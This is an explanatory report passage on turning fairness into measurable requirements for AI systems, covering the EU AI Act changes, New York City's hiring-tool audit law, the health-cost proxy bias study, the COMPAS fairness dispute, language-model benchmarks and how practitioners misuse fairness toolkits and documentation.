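That is a reasonable argument, since a vendor can hardly build to a standard that does not exist. But a grace period for systems already on the market extends the effect of the delay beyond the new dates. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of its filter before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Vendors therefore have some reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even where a change would make the filter fairer. Privacy and anti-discrimination law still apply to such a filter.

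The Omnibus also weakened a duty that was already in force. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support staff learning, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge.

The new law makes ethical work easier in one respect, by reducing the conflict between privacy and tests for racial bias. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as applicants' race, to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission, under strict conditions, to organisations that use those systems, such as employers, and to providers and users of other AI. They may use sensitive data only if they cannot do the test with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Only authorised people may have access, nobody may pass the data on, and the organisation must delete the data once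 it has corrected the bias. The law expressly does not oblige the newly included organisations to look for bias, and it does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City wrote a bias calculation for hiring tools into its own rules instead of waiting for a standards body. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

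The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the group it selects most often. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and the tool selects 120 men and 80 women. That is 20% of each group, so the ratio is a perfect 1.0. But suppose only 100 of the men and 50 of the women are qualified, and the tool selects 90 of those men and 40 of those women, along with 30 unqualified men and 40 unqualified women. It has then wrongly rejected 10% of the qualified men and 20% of the qualified women. A bad ratio also has no direct consequence under this law. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

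The larger problem is the definition of a hiring tool. The law covers only software that can "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If recruiters also consider a CV and a cover letter, the employer can decide that the filter's score does not outweigh the rest and that the law therefore does not apply. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight recruiters give the score, and the employer does not have to publish its reasoning.

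For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). An employer that published nothing might have been breaking the law, might not have used such a tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been good, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not cover them.

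*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 people who worked in or studied this auditing system, reaches a similar conclusion. It found that the law left auditors, vendors and employers to decide for themselves what a hiring tool was and who counted as an independent auditor. It attributes the narrow definition partly to industry lobbying and reports that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed.

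The city had more power to investigate than the students did, but used little of it. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. This is not surprising, since applicants cannot complain about software that nobody has told them about. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of the silence that Wright and colleagues recorded was therefore probably a breach of the law, although nobody knows how much.

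The AI Act also lets some providers judge that their systems are not high-risk, but they must document that judgement, register the system and show authorities the document on request. The exception does not apply to software that profiles people, which would normally include a filter that ranks applicants.

### The case for flexible standards

A standard can set precise tests and limits that are wrong, and a company that follows it has little reason to do better. This is a risk of responding to the New York case by making every standard precise. The 0.8 rule of thumb, which comes from American federal guidelines of 1978, works badly for small groups. If ten men and ten women apply and an employer picks five men and four women, the ratio is 0.8. If the employer picks one fewer woman, the ratio falls to 0.6. A universal two-point limit on error rates would have the same weakness.

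A mistake of this kind would be especially serious in a harmonised European standard, because authorities would have to presume that systems built to the standard were lawful. Standards bodies also revise their work slowly. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, and engineers may be building hiring software quite differently by then.

Stanford HAI reports recent studies in which training techniques meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse. For example, gains in privacy reduced fairness. It finds no established framework for making these trade-offs, so a committee that set a strict limit for fairness today could force companies to give up an unknown amount of privacy or accuracy. The right balance also differs between uses. A hospital might accept many false alarms from a program that looks for tumours, while a police force should accept very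 few from one that identifies suspects. IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 can apply to both because they leave the limits to people who know how the system will be used.

These are good reasons to be flexible about methods, but much weaker reasons to let a company decide in private whether a rule applies to it. Local Law 144 seems to have failed on this point, because its formula was detailed but employers could avoid it altogether. A standard could let each company choose its own measure of fairness, but require it to publish the measure and the limit before testing. Some companies would choose easy limits, but a regulator could compare those limits with the ones similar companies chose and check whether the product had met them.

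## Why a value is hard to turn into a measurable requirement

Before a company can publish a fairness measure and a limit, it has to choose them. The team building the hiring filter goes through four steps, and it can make a different kind of mistake at each:

1. Value: the company wants the filter to be fair. Its managers may agree on the word while meaning different things by it.
2. Definition: the team decides that qualified men and qualified women should run the same risk of wrongful rejection. That leaves out other things applicants may care about, such as getting an explanation.
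3. Measured quantity: the team tests the filter on the old applications of people the company hired, with managers' ratings as the proxy for being qualified. Apart from any bias in the ratings, the applicants whom the company turned away have none at all.
4. Threshold: the team allows a gap of two percentage points. That may be too generous, or too fine for the number of applicants.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms blamed on unfair software begin in this chain. They borrow their approach from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things nobody can observe, such as intelligence or political ideology, which they call constructs. Social scientists ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning it gives the same result when nothing has changed, and whether it is valid, meaning it captures the intended construct.

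Software can measure even a simple, clearly defined quantity unreliably. Universal Credit, a British benefit, depends on a claimant's monthly income. According to Human Rights Watch, its software added up the wages that reached a claimant's account during a one-month period that started when the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, and so get less money. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have found the fault by checking whether the result changed with the start date.

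American school districts used software to score teachers by changes in their students' test results. A respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Few people improve that much in a year, so at least one of the scores was probably wrong. Districts nevertheless used such scores to decide whether teachers kept their jobs.

### Medical spending in place of medical need

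A measure can also be stable and still capture the wrong thing. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used tool that predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated it as a measure of need. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

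The researchers had the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the software's inputs and scores. The hospital automatically flagged patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The software did not use race as an input.

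The gap arose because health systems spend less on Black patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for a Black patient cost an average of $1,801 less a year. All of these patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors could reduce the care people get. The software predicted the resulting costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A team that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have concluded that the software was fair.

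Other checks would have exposed the problem. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects and apply several of them to this case. The remaining answers below follow from the hospital's figures.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Answer for the health-care software |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Yes, because sicker patients generally cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, because costs also depend on access to care |
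| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measures of the construct? | Probably with other tools that predict costs, but those have the same fault |
| Discriminant | Do the scores pick up some other construct? | Yes, access to care, which differs by race |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts outside the model? | Not equally, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score |
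| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what researchers already know? | Poorly, because Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses but almost the same average score |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Black patients who needed extra care were more likely to miss out |

The convergent check is the easiest to misread. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten leading programs, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. That comparison would have reassured a developer who relied on it, since much of the industry had chosen the same proxy.

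To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real program could be expected to match this, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which software can only predict.

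The researchers then trained three new programs the same way but with different targets. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. The figure was 21.0% for avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for the number of chronic illnesses that flared up during the year. Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share without any fairness technique. But the illness-based program was less useful to a health system mainly interested in saving money, because the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost-based one.

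The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new target may still understate the needs of patients with poor access to care, because it relies partly on recorded illnesses and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

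### Fairness definitions that cannot all hold

Even with a better proxy, developers still have to choose a definition of fairness. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. They correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that the label was equally trustworthy for both groups, because about the same share of Black and white defendants labelled high-risk did reoffend.

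Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two kinds of fairness are incompatible whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
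- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.

They are related as follows:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The formula comes from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1−FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of people flagged wrongly. Dividing that number by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

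Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups, but half of group A reoffends and only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
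| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A judge can trust a flag equally in either group, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The last two factors in the formula are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from p/(1−p), which is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even if the positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) were the same for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Among defendants who reoffended, COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black than white defendants, which raised the false positive rate for Black defendants further. Some critics objected that ProPublica's threshold for "high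 risk", a score of 4 out of 10, was too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at 7.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, even if it misses some reoffenders, because both false positive rates are then zero. Tools that predict human behaviour don't come close to this.

Defenders of fairness measures reply that a team rarely needs exact equality. Suppose the court uses a stricter cut-off for group A, and the tool now flags 420 of its members, 70 of them wrongly. The false positive rate in group A falls to 14%, so the gap narrows from fifteen points to nine. A flag is now right 83% of the time in group A and 80% in group B, which is still close. But the tool misses 30% of reoffenders in group A instead of 20%, and in some settings the law forbids a different cut-off for each race. *Beyond incompatibility*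 (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers an algorithm for making such compromises, though someone still has to decide how much each criterion should count. The paper discusses using the algorithm in credit scoring and criminal justice.

Teams can often find a less discriminatory model too. Chouldechova's result rules out a combination of properties, but it does not imply that a company's current model is the best available, so it is a weak justification for keeping that model if the company has never looked for an alternative. The three health-care programs all performed reasonably well on each other's targets, yet one selected nearly twice the share of Black patients that another did.

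Jacobs and Wallach argue that the dispute over COMPAS is about values, and that conducting it in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people affected to take part. A defendant who would not reoffend has most reason to care about false positives, whereas a judge may care most that the label means the same thing for everyone. Calculation cannot settle which concern should take priority. A public body can face the same choice, as Amsterdam did when it picked a fairness definition for its welfare algorithm. A team that leaves the choice to fairness software may end up with its default measure.

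The base rates are also open to question. COMPAS counts a person as reoffending after a new arrest within two years, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. If the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the difference between 51% and 39% may reflect policing, yet it would count as a real difference in behaviour under both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes asking what causes the recorded difference, and whether a person would have received the same prediction had their race been different. These questions are closer to what many people mean by discrimination, but answering them takes assumptions about causes that data alone cannot confirm, so two honest teams could reach different answers from the same records.

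### A fair model in an unfair process

Applicants are affected by the company's whole decision, and the filter is only one part of it. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects 10 of 100 qualified men and 10 of 100 qualified women, so the gap is zero and within the two-point limit. Recruiters then review the rejections and reinstate eight of the men but only three of the women. The company has now turned away 2% of the qualified men and 7% of the qualified women, although the filter still meets its requirement.

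Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, use the term "framing trap" for cases where developers guarantee that a model is fair but people want a fair institution. Their example is a risk score with a guarantee about racial disparities. If judges follow the score only some of the time, the guarantee may not hold, and if they depart from it more often for one group, the guarantee may be meaningless.

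The health-care study has some evidence on this point, because doctors had a say in who joined the programme. The software referred patients with above-average scores to their doctors, who could consider other information. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and Obermeyer and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have produced 26.9%. Administrative factors also affected who enrolled, so the figures do not isolate the doctors' judgement. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that human review will correct a flawed measure.

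Selbst and colleagues describe four other traps, including the portability trap. Programmers value reusable code, so a company may sell a filter that suited one employer to another whose jobs and applicants are different. The errors that matter most also change with the setting, from wrongful rejections in hiring to wrongful flags in a criminal court.

The formalism trap is treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. The law often considers the reason for a decision as well as its outcome, so dismissing an employee can be legal or illegal depending on why it was done. The 0.8 ratio used in hiring audits is only the first step in an American discrimination case. The employer can argue that its hiring test is relevant to the job, and the other side can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

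Introducing software also changes people's behaviour, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. A judge might defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as interference. Courts have several reasons to punish, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score covers only the danger of releasing someone and may draw attention away from the other reasons. Schools that knew how the scoring software worked encouraged teachers to teach to the test. Developers can't observe these changes by testing a model before release.

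The solutionism trap is the assumption that the answer must involve software. A team that starts with a model and gradually accounts for more of its surroundings may never ask whether to build it. For a court, a better remedy for missed hearings could be as simple as reminders.

Selbst and colleagues recommend that developers include at least one social element, such as the people who act on the scores, in whatever they evaluate. They accept that nobody can plan for every circumstance. The advice is easier to follow for an employer that builds its own filter than for a vendor with hundreds of customers, since the vendor may never learn which rejections recruiters overturned. They argue from examples and earlier research on technology, and do not measure how often each trap occurs.

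Chatham House, a London policy institute, went further in an analysis written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. It argued that nobody can express concepts such as fairness in testable numbers, and that machines can offer at best an illusion of ethical behaviour. Numbers can still show that a system is unfair, although Chatham House is right that no score proves a system fair. The hospital's patients would have been worse off if researchers had refused to measure unfairness.

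### What changes with language models

The measures described so far need a decision, a correct answer and a known group. A hiring filter has all three, at least approximately, because it rejects people, some of them are qualified, and the company may know their sex. With a language model, all three can be missing. If a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarise an application, the summary could leave out a promotion or say that a woman "helped with" a project she led. Many different summaries would be acceptable, so the developer cannot simply count wrong ones. The affected groups are also unclear. The same chatbot might later translate a letter for someone else, and its output could harm the user, the person described or a later reader. The developer usually knows nothing about these people.

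Developers therefore rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are still proxies, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, finds that people who evaluate AI have paid little attention to whether their tests measure what they are supposed to.

Safety benchmarks illustrate the problem. HELM Safety averages results from tests of social bias, dangerous requests, misinformation and needless refusals, among others, so two models with the same average could have quite different faults. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, too close to distinguish them well. On another benchmark, AILuminate, most systems earn "good" or "very good" ratings in ordinary use, but nearly all score lower when testers deliberately try to get around their safeguards.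 Safety in ordinary use and safety against determined attackers are different properties, and a high score for one is weak evidence of the other.

Setting several requirements at once is also difficult because work on one goal can undo progress on another. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, Cresswell (2025) describes how each pair among five goals (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and honest estimates of uncertainty) can interfere with each other. The paper does not establish how often these conflicts occur. Stanford HAI makes the stronger claim that they arise consistently, based on three experimental studies that support it to varying degrees.

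Kemmerzell and Schreiner's *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI* (2024) is the most direct test of whether these goals conflict. They trained image classifiers on four sets of face photographs, pursued one goal at a time, and measured the effect on the others. For privacy, they used differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to make it hard to tell whether a particular person's data was used. According to Stanford HAI's account of the results, this improved privacy on all four sets but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy, with accuracy falling by as much as 33 percentage points. Fairness techniques worked only on the set with the greatest demographic imbalance. Adding more varied training images, a method meant to make models more robust, also improved accuracy and explainability, with only small losses in privacy and fairness. Conflicts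 between goals were common, but their size depended heavily on the method.

Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, studied federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without sharing their records. Each institution trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model. The researchers simulated 50 institutions and used four datasets, including brain scans for Alzheimer's disease and credit card transactions. Noise added for privacy made the model's performance less even across institutions, because an error of about five patients hardly matters to a hospital that counts 500 cases but could ruin the figures of one that counts ten. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy in the Alzheimer's test fell by 14.8 percentage points.

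Trying to make the model fairer also weakened privacy. When Wasif and colleagues gave more weight to institutions for which the model worked badly, accuracy fell and attackers could extract more information about the training data. A likely reason is that the model then fits a small number of records more closely. But "fairness" in this study means similar performance for each participating institution, not equal treatment of men and women or of racial groups, so the study cannot show whether privacy protection would make a hiring filter discriminate.

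In the third study, the only one of the three on language models, Cecchini and colleagues (2024) scored 11 models on robustness, accuracy and avoidance of toxic content. GPT-4 scored highest on robustness and accuracy, while the much smaller Llama 2 7B scored highest on avoiding toxicity, with 0.98 out of 1. Mistral 7B was robust but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxicity. These models differ in size, data and developer, so the ranking cannot show that training a model to avoid toxic content made it less accurate. To test that, researchers would have to compare copies of the same model with and without that training.

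None of the three studies did this, so they offer little support, at least for language models, for Stanford HAI's statement that gains in safety can reduce accuracy. The conflict is plausible because a model that refuses more requests will also refuse some harmless ones, and HELM Safety includes a test for refusals of harmless requests. Stanford HAI cautions that the studies concern specific tasks rather than general-purpose AI.

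Some of the conflicts also depend on budget. Wasif and colleagues tried two methods that protect the institutions' contributions with cryptography instead of noise, and performance stayed more even. According to Stanford HAI, these methods needed two to three times as much computing power. A large hospital could probably pay for that, but the cost could exclude the small hospitals that the noise harms most.

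## Why ethics tools and documentation often change little

Few teams write their own fairness tests. They can download free software that computes error rates or charts a model's behaviour, and they can copy a checklist or a document template from a larger company. Each of these aids should lead to a decision about the product, as these examples from the hiring filter show:

| Aid | What the team gets | How it could change the hiring filter |
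|---|---|---|
| Fairness toolkit (Fairlearn, AIF360) | Error rates for each group and methods for narrowing the gaps | The team sees a ten-point gap and retrains the filter before launch |
| Explanation tool (SHAP, LIME) | A chart of how much each input moved a score | The team finds that postcodes affect the scores and removes them |
| Checklist | Questions to answer at each stage of a project | Someone asks how the filter treats people returning from parental leave |
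| Model card | A short description of a model's purpose, test results and limits | An employer learns that the vendor tested the filter only on office jobs, and doesn't use it for warehouse jobs |
| Impact assessment | An account, written before launch, of whom the system could harm and how | Managers add human review or drop the project |

None of these changes happens unless someone notices the problem and has the time and authority to act on it.

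### How the software works

To use Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360, an engineer supplies a hiring filter's decisions, the correct answers and each applicant's sex. The software computes error rates and offers ways to narrow a gap between men and women. The engineer can give some applicants more weight in the training data, penalise unequal errors while the model trains, or leave the model alone and set different cut-offs for men and women. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes AIF360 as having more than 71 measures of bias and nine methods of reducing it. IBM advised using it only for decisions that allocate something or assess a risk, and where the protected groups are well defined. A hiring filter meets those conditions, but most uses of a chatbot do not.

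SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for a single prediction among the inputs. Suppose the filter gives the average applicant 40 points and one applicant 80. It would have given her 50 based on her experience alone and 60 based on her test result alone. If experience comes first, it adds 10 points and the test result adds 30. If the test result comes first, each adds 20. SHAP averages the two orders, so experience gets 15 points and the test result 25, which add up to the 40 points separating her from the average. LIME instead makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records the filter's scores for them, and fits a simple formula to the results.

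Both methods describe how the model uses its inputs, but they can't show whether the model is right. A filter trained on ratings from biased managers would produce charts as tidy as a fair filter's.

### Trusting the charts too much

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether such charts help data scientists find faults. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that used 1994 American census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, a type of model that is easier to read because each input contributes separately to the prediction. The researchers had planted several common faults in the data. For instance, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model associated being exactly that age with unusually high earnings.

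Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd about age 38. Only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three different names. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

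A follow-up survey of 197 people used the same data and models. About half the respondents saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model as more ready for use than not. One person who had seen the correct charts concluded that ethnicity and gender had little effect on the predictions. The charts could not establish that, because marital status ranked as the top predictor and may have carried some of the same information as gender.

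Everyone in both studies had an explanation tool, so the results do not show whether people would have done better without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a controlled experiment with 119 practitioners. Those who had static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as a control group without explanation tools, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. The researchers expected interactive tools, which let people change an input and see how the prediction changes, to encourage more careful thought. People who used these tools worked harder but still settled for inaccurate answers.

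The researchers' explanation is that people stop looking once they have a plausible answer. Their example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. A practitioner asked what would change the prediction for a 37-year-old passenger from survival to death might well choose an age of 70. This answer is plausible, but the model would still predict survival because the passenger was travelling first class. People can find many such plausible explanations in a chart. Experience may not help much. More experienced people were somewhat less eager to deploy the model in the 2020 study, but experience did not seem to protect participants in the later experiment.

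### Deleting the sensitive attribute

People also misuse fairness toolkits. In a 2022 study, Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners who had all met fairness problems at work use Fairlearn and AIF360 for the first time. The practitioners first built a model to help teachers decide which students needed extra tutoring, using about 650 records from Portuguese secondary schools. Then, in an hour-long interview, they thought aloud while they explored the toolkits and tried to apply one.

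Nine of the 11 treated sex as a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. None of the seven considered whether another input might stand in for the missing one. The hospital software that favoured white patients had not used race as an input either. If a hiring filter marks people down for career breaks, and more women than men have taken one, it will keep rejecting more women after the engineers delete the sex column. If they also delete the column from the test data, they will no longer see the gap. There can be good legal reasons to keep sex out of a model, but leaving it out does not replace testing the model for bias.

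The toolkits also influenced what people chose to build. Of the seven participants who had set out to predict a quantity, five switched to sorting students into categories after finding that the toolkits supported this better. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the tool. The switch could matter to students if a school has few tutoring places, because a pass-or-fail prediction does not distinguish a student who narrowly fails from one who is far behind. Most participants also copied code from the toolkits' worked examples, even though they had said that a fairness analysis needed advice from people who knew the subject.

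The hour-long interviews encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would take the same shortcuts under the time limits at work. The researchers also surveyed 56 practitioners, though many skipped questions. Of the 24 who said how they would approach a fairness problem, 14 would look for the fastest available solution. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, and 22 of 24 said demand from stakeholders was important in whether they tested for fairness at all. A free toolkit reduces the cost of testing but does not create that demand.

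### Running every measure

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) compared 30 practitioners with different amounts of experience. They asked each one to investigate whether a model could predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty had already used the toolkits Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness measures, so they did this task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one, and then did a similar task about the use of medical services.

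Twelve of the 30 people ran all the toolkit's measures without considering what each one meant, and declared the model satisfactory when some of the numbers, often chosen arbitrarily, looked acceptable. They included six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with the most.

Fairness measures can disagree about the same model, as they did about COMPAS, so a team that runs several and picks one after seeing the results can easily pass. With 71 measures to choose from, almost any model will look fair on at least one, and the team can truthfully report whichever shows the smallest difference between groups.

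Balayn and colleagues also found a benefit. The newcomers did not naturally think about fairness before the tutorial, but afterwards they discussed, if sometimes only superficially, whether their model's results might be unfair and how to weigh one measure against another. The toolkit may not be the only cause, since the interviewers had also asked about harm, and one participant said the conversation had made more difference than the software. The study found no sign that the toolkits made people more or less likely to consider wider questions of harm, such as whether a hospital should use a prediction for this purpose at all.

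How people had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. Half of those who had learned about the measures mainly through code looked at every measure without reflecting on what it meant. All ten who had discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to suit the case. The groups are small, and people who seek out such discussions may already be more careful, but the result suggests that a company would gain more from arranging these discussions than from installing another software library.

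### What the tools leave out

Later research has found much the same problems. In the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that practitioners, including those whose job is responsible AI, lack the expertise for the work. Studies from 2021 to 2025 describe practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits but did not understand the difference between common measures, such as disparate impact, which compares how often a system selects people from each group, and equal opportunity, which compares how often it selects the qualified people in each group. The number of papers does not show how many practitioners lack expertise, because a paper can report the problem based on accounts from a few people. But both the interviews and the observed tasks suggest that the problem exists.

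Better training would not be enough, because the tools cover only part of the work. They are often criticised as too abstract, and many studies also report that they concentrate on a model's outputs and give little help with choosing the problem or labelling the data. A fairness toolkit accepts whatever the engineer enters as the correct answer, so it would not have flagged the hospital software's use of costs in place of medical need, which the developers chose before there was anything to test.

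Companies often hire outside firms to label training examples, and the labellers have few ways to object when their instructions are biased. A company that sells an AI service may also be unable to test it for fairness, because the customer holds the sensitive data.

Checklists can cover these earlier stages, since a question about the choice of target is easy to add. But a company usually wants a single checklist for all its products. Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that designers make such aids general so that they suit many uses, but the aids can then lack the detail needed to apply them. A team can truthfully tick "we have considered the affected groups" after a five-minute conversation. Some data scientists and product managers now rewrite the items for their own product and build them into their existing procedures, which researchers rarely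 saw in earlier years.

Others try to make the guidance itself more specific. In *Moving Beyond Principles*, Burtscher and Dolata (2026) arranged fairness practices in a matrix by job role and by how binding each practice is, so that engineers and managers can each find their duties at every stage. They derived the matrix from 60 academic, policy and practitioner sources, so it still needs to be tested in a working company.

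### When the document becomes the goal

Practitioners had good reason to want more documentation. In many of the studies from before 2023, teams kept few or no records of their responsible AI work. Some teams later could not explain a model's results because nobody had recorded how colleagues chose its inputs and measures. Records have since become more standardised.

But a document that a company requires before launch can stop matching the product. Suppose the hiring filter needs a model card. An engineer with a deadline adapts the card from the previous project, and the project manager checks only that it exists, because judging its contents would take a day. Three months later the team retrains the filter without updating the card, which now describes a model the company no longer uses. Even if the card recorded a ten-point gap, the launch could still go ahead, just as a vendor with that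 gap could keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

In the review by Deng and colleagues, practitioners describe documents that fall behind rapidly changing models, unclear responsibility for updating them, and records with little connection to other controls. Many fear that tight budgets and deadlines will turn documentation into box-ticking, or what critics call compliance theatre. This evidence comes from interviews, so it does not show what share of model cards are out of date. Even a neglected card gives a later investigator somewhere to start. The review also reports calls to document earlier choices, such as the problem, the dataset and the assumptions behind the model, as well as the final test results.

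### What AI developers disclose

Outsiders depend on documentation even more than colleagues do, and the companies that build the largest models have recently published less of it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores these companies on how much they disclose about their models. According to Stanford HAI, the average rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclose least about training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release. The average can also fall when new companies join the index or its questions become harder, so the drop does not prove that any particular company became more secretive.

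Companies choose which test results to publish. Stanford HAI finds that almost all leading developers report scores on capability tests, such as general knowledge or programming, but results on responsible AI benchmarks remain sparse. Developers may run more of these tests than they publish, but a customer who wants to compare two models for bias will often find no figures. A company that did badly on such a test has no reason to be the only one to publish its score. There is also no standardised data for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

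### Tools designed with the people who use them

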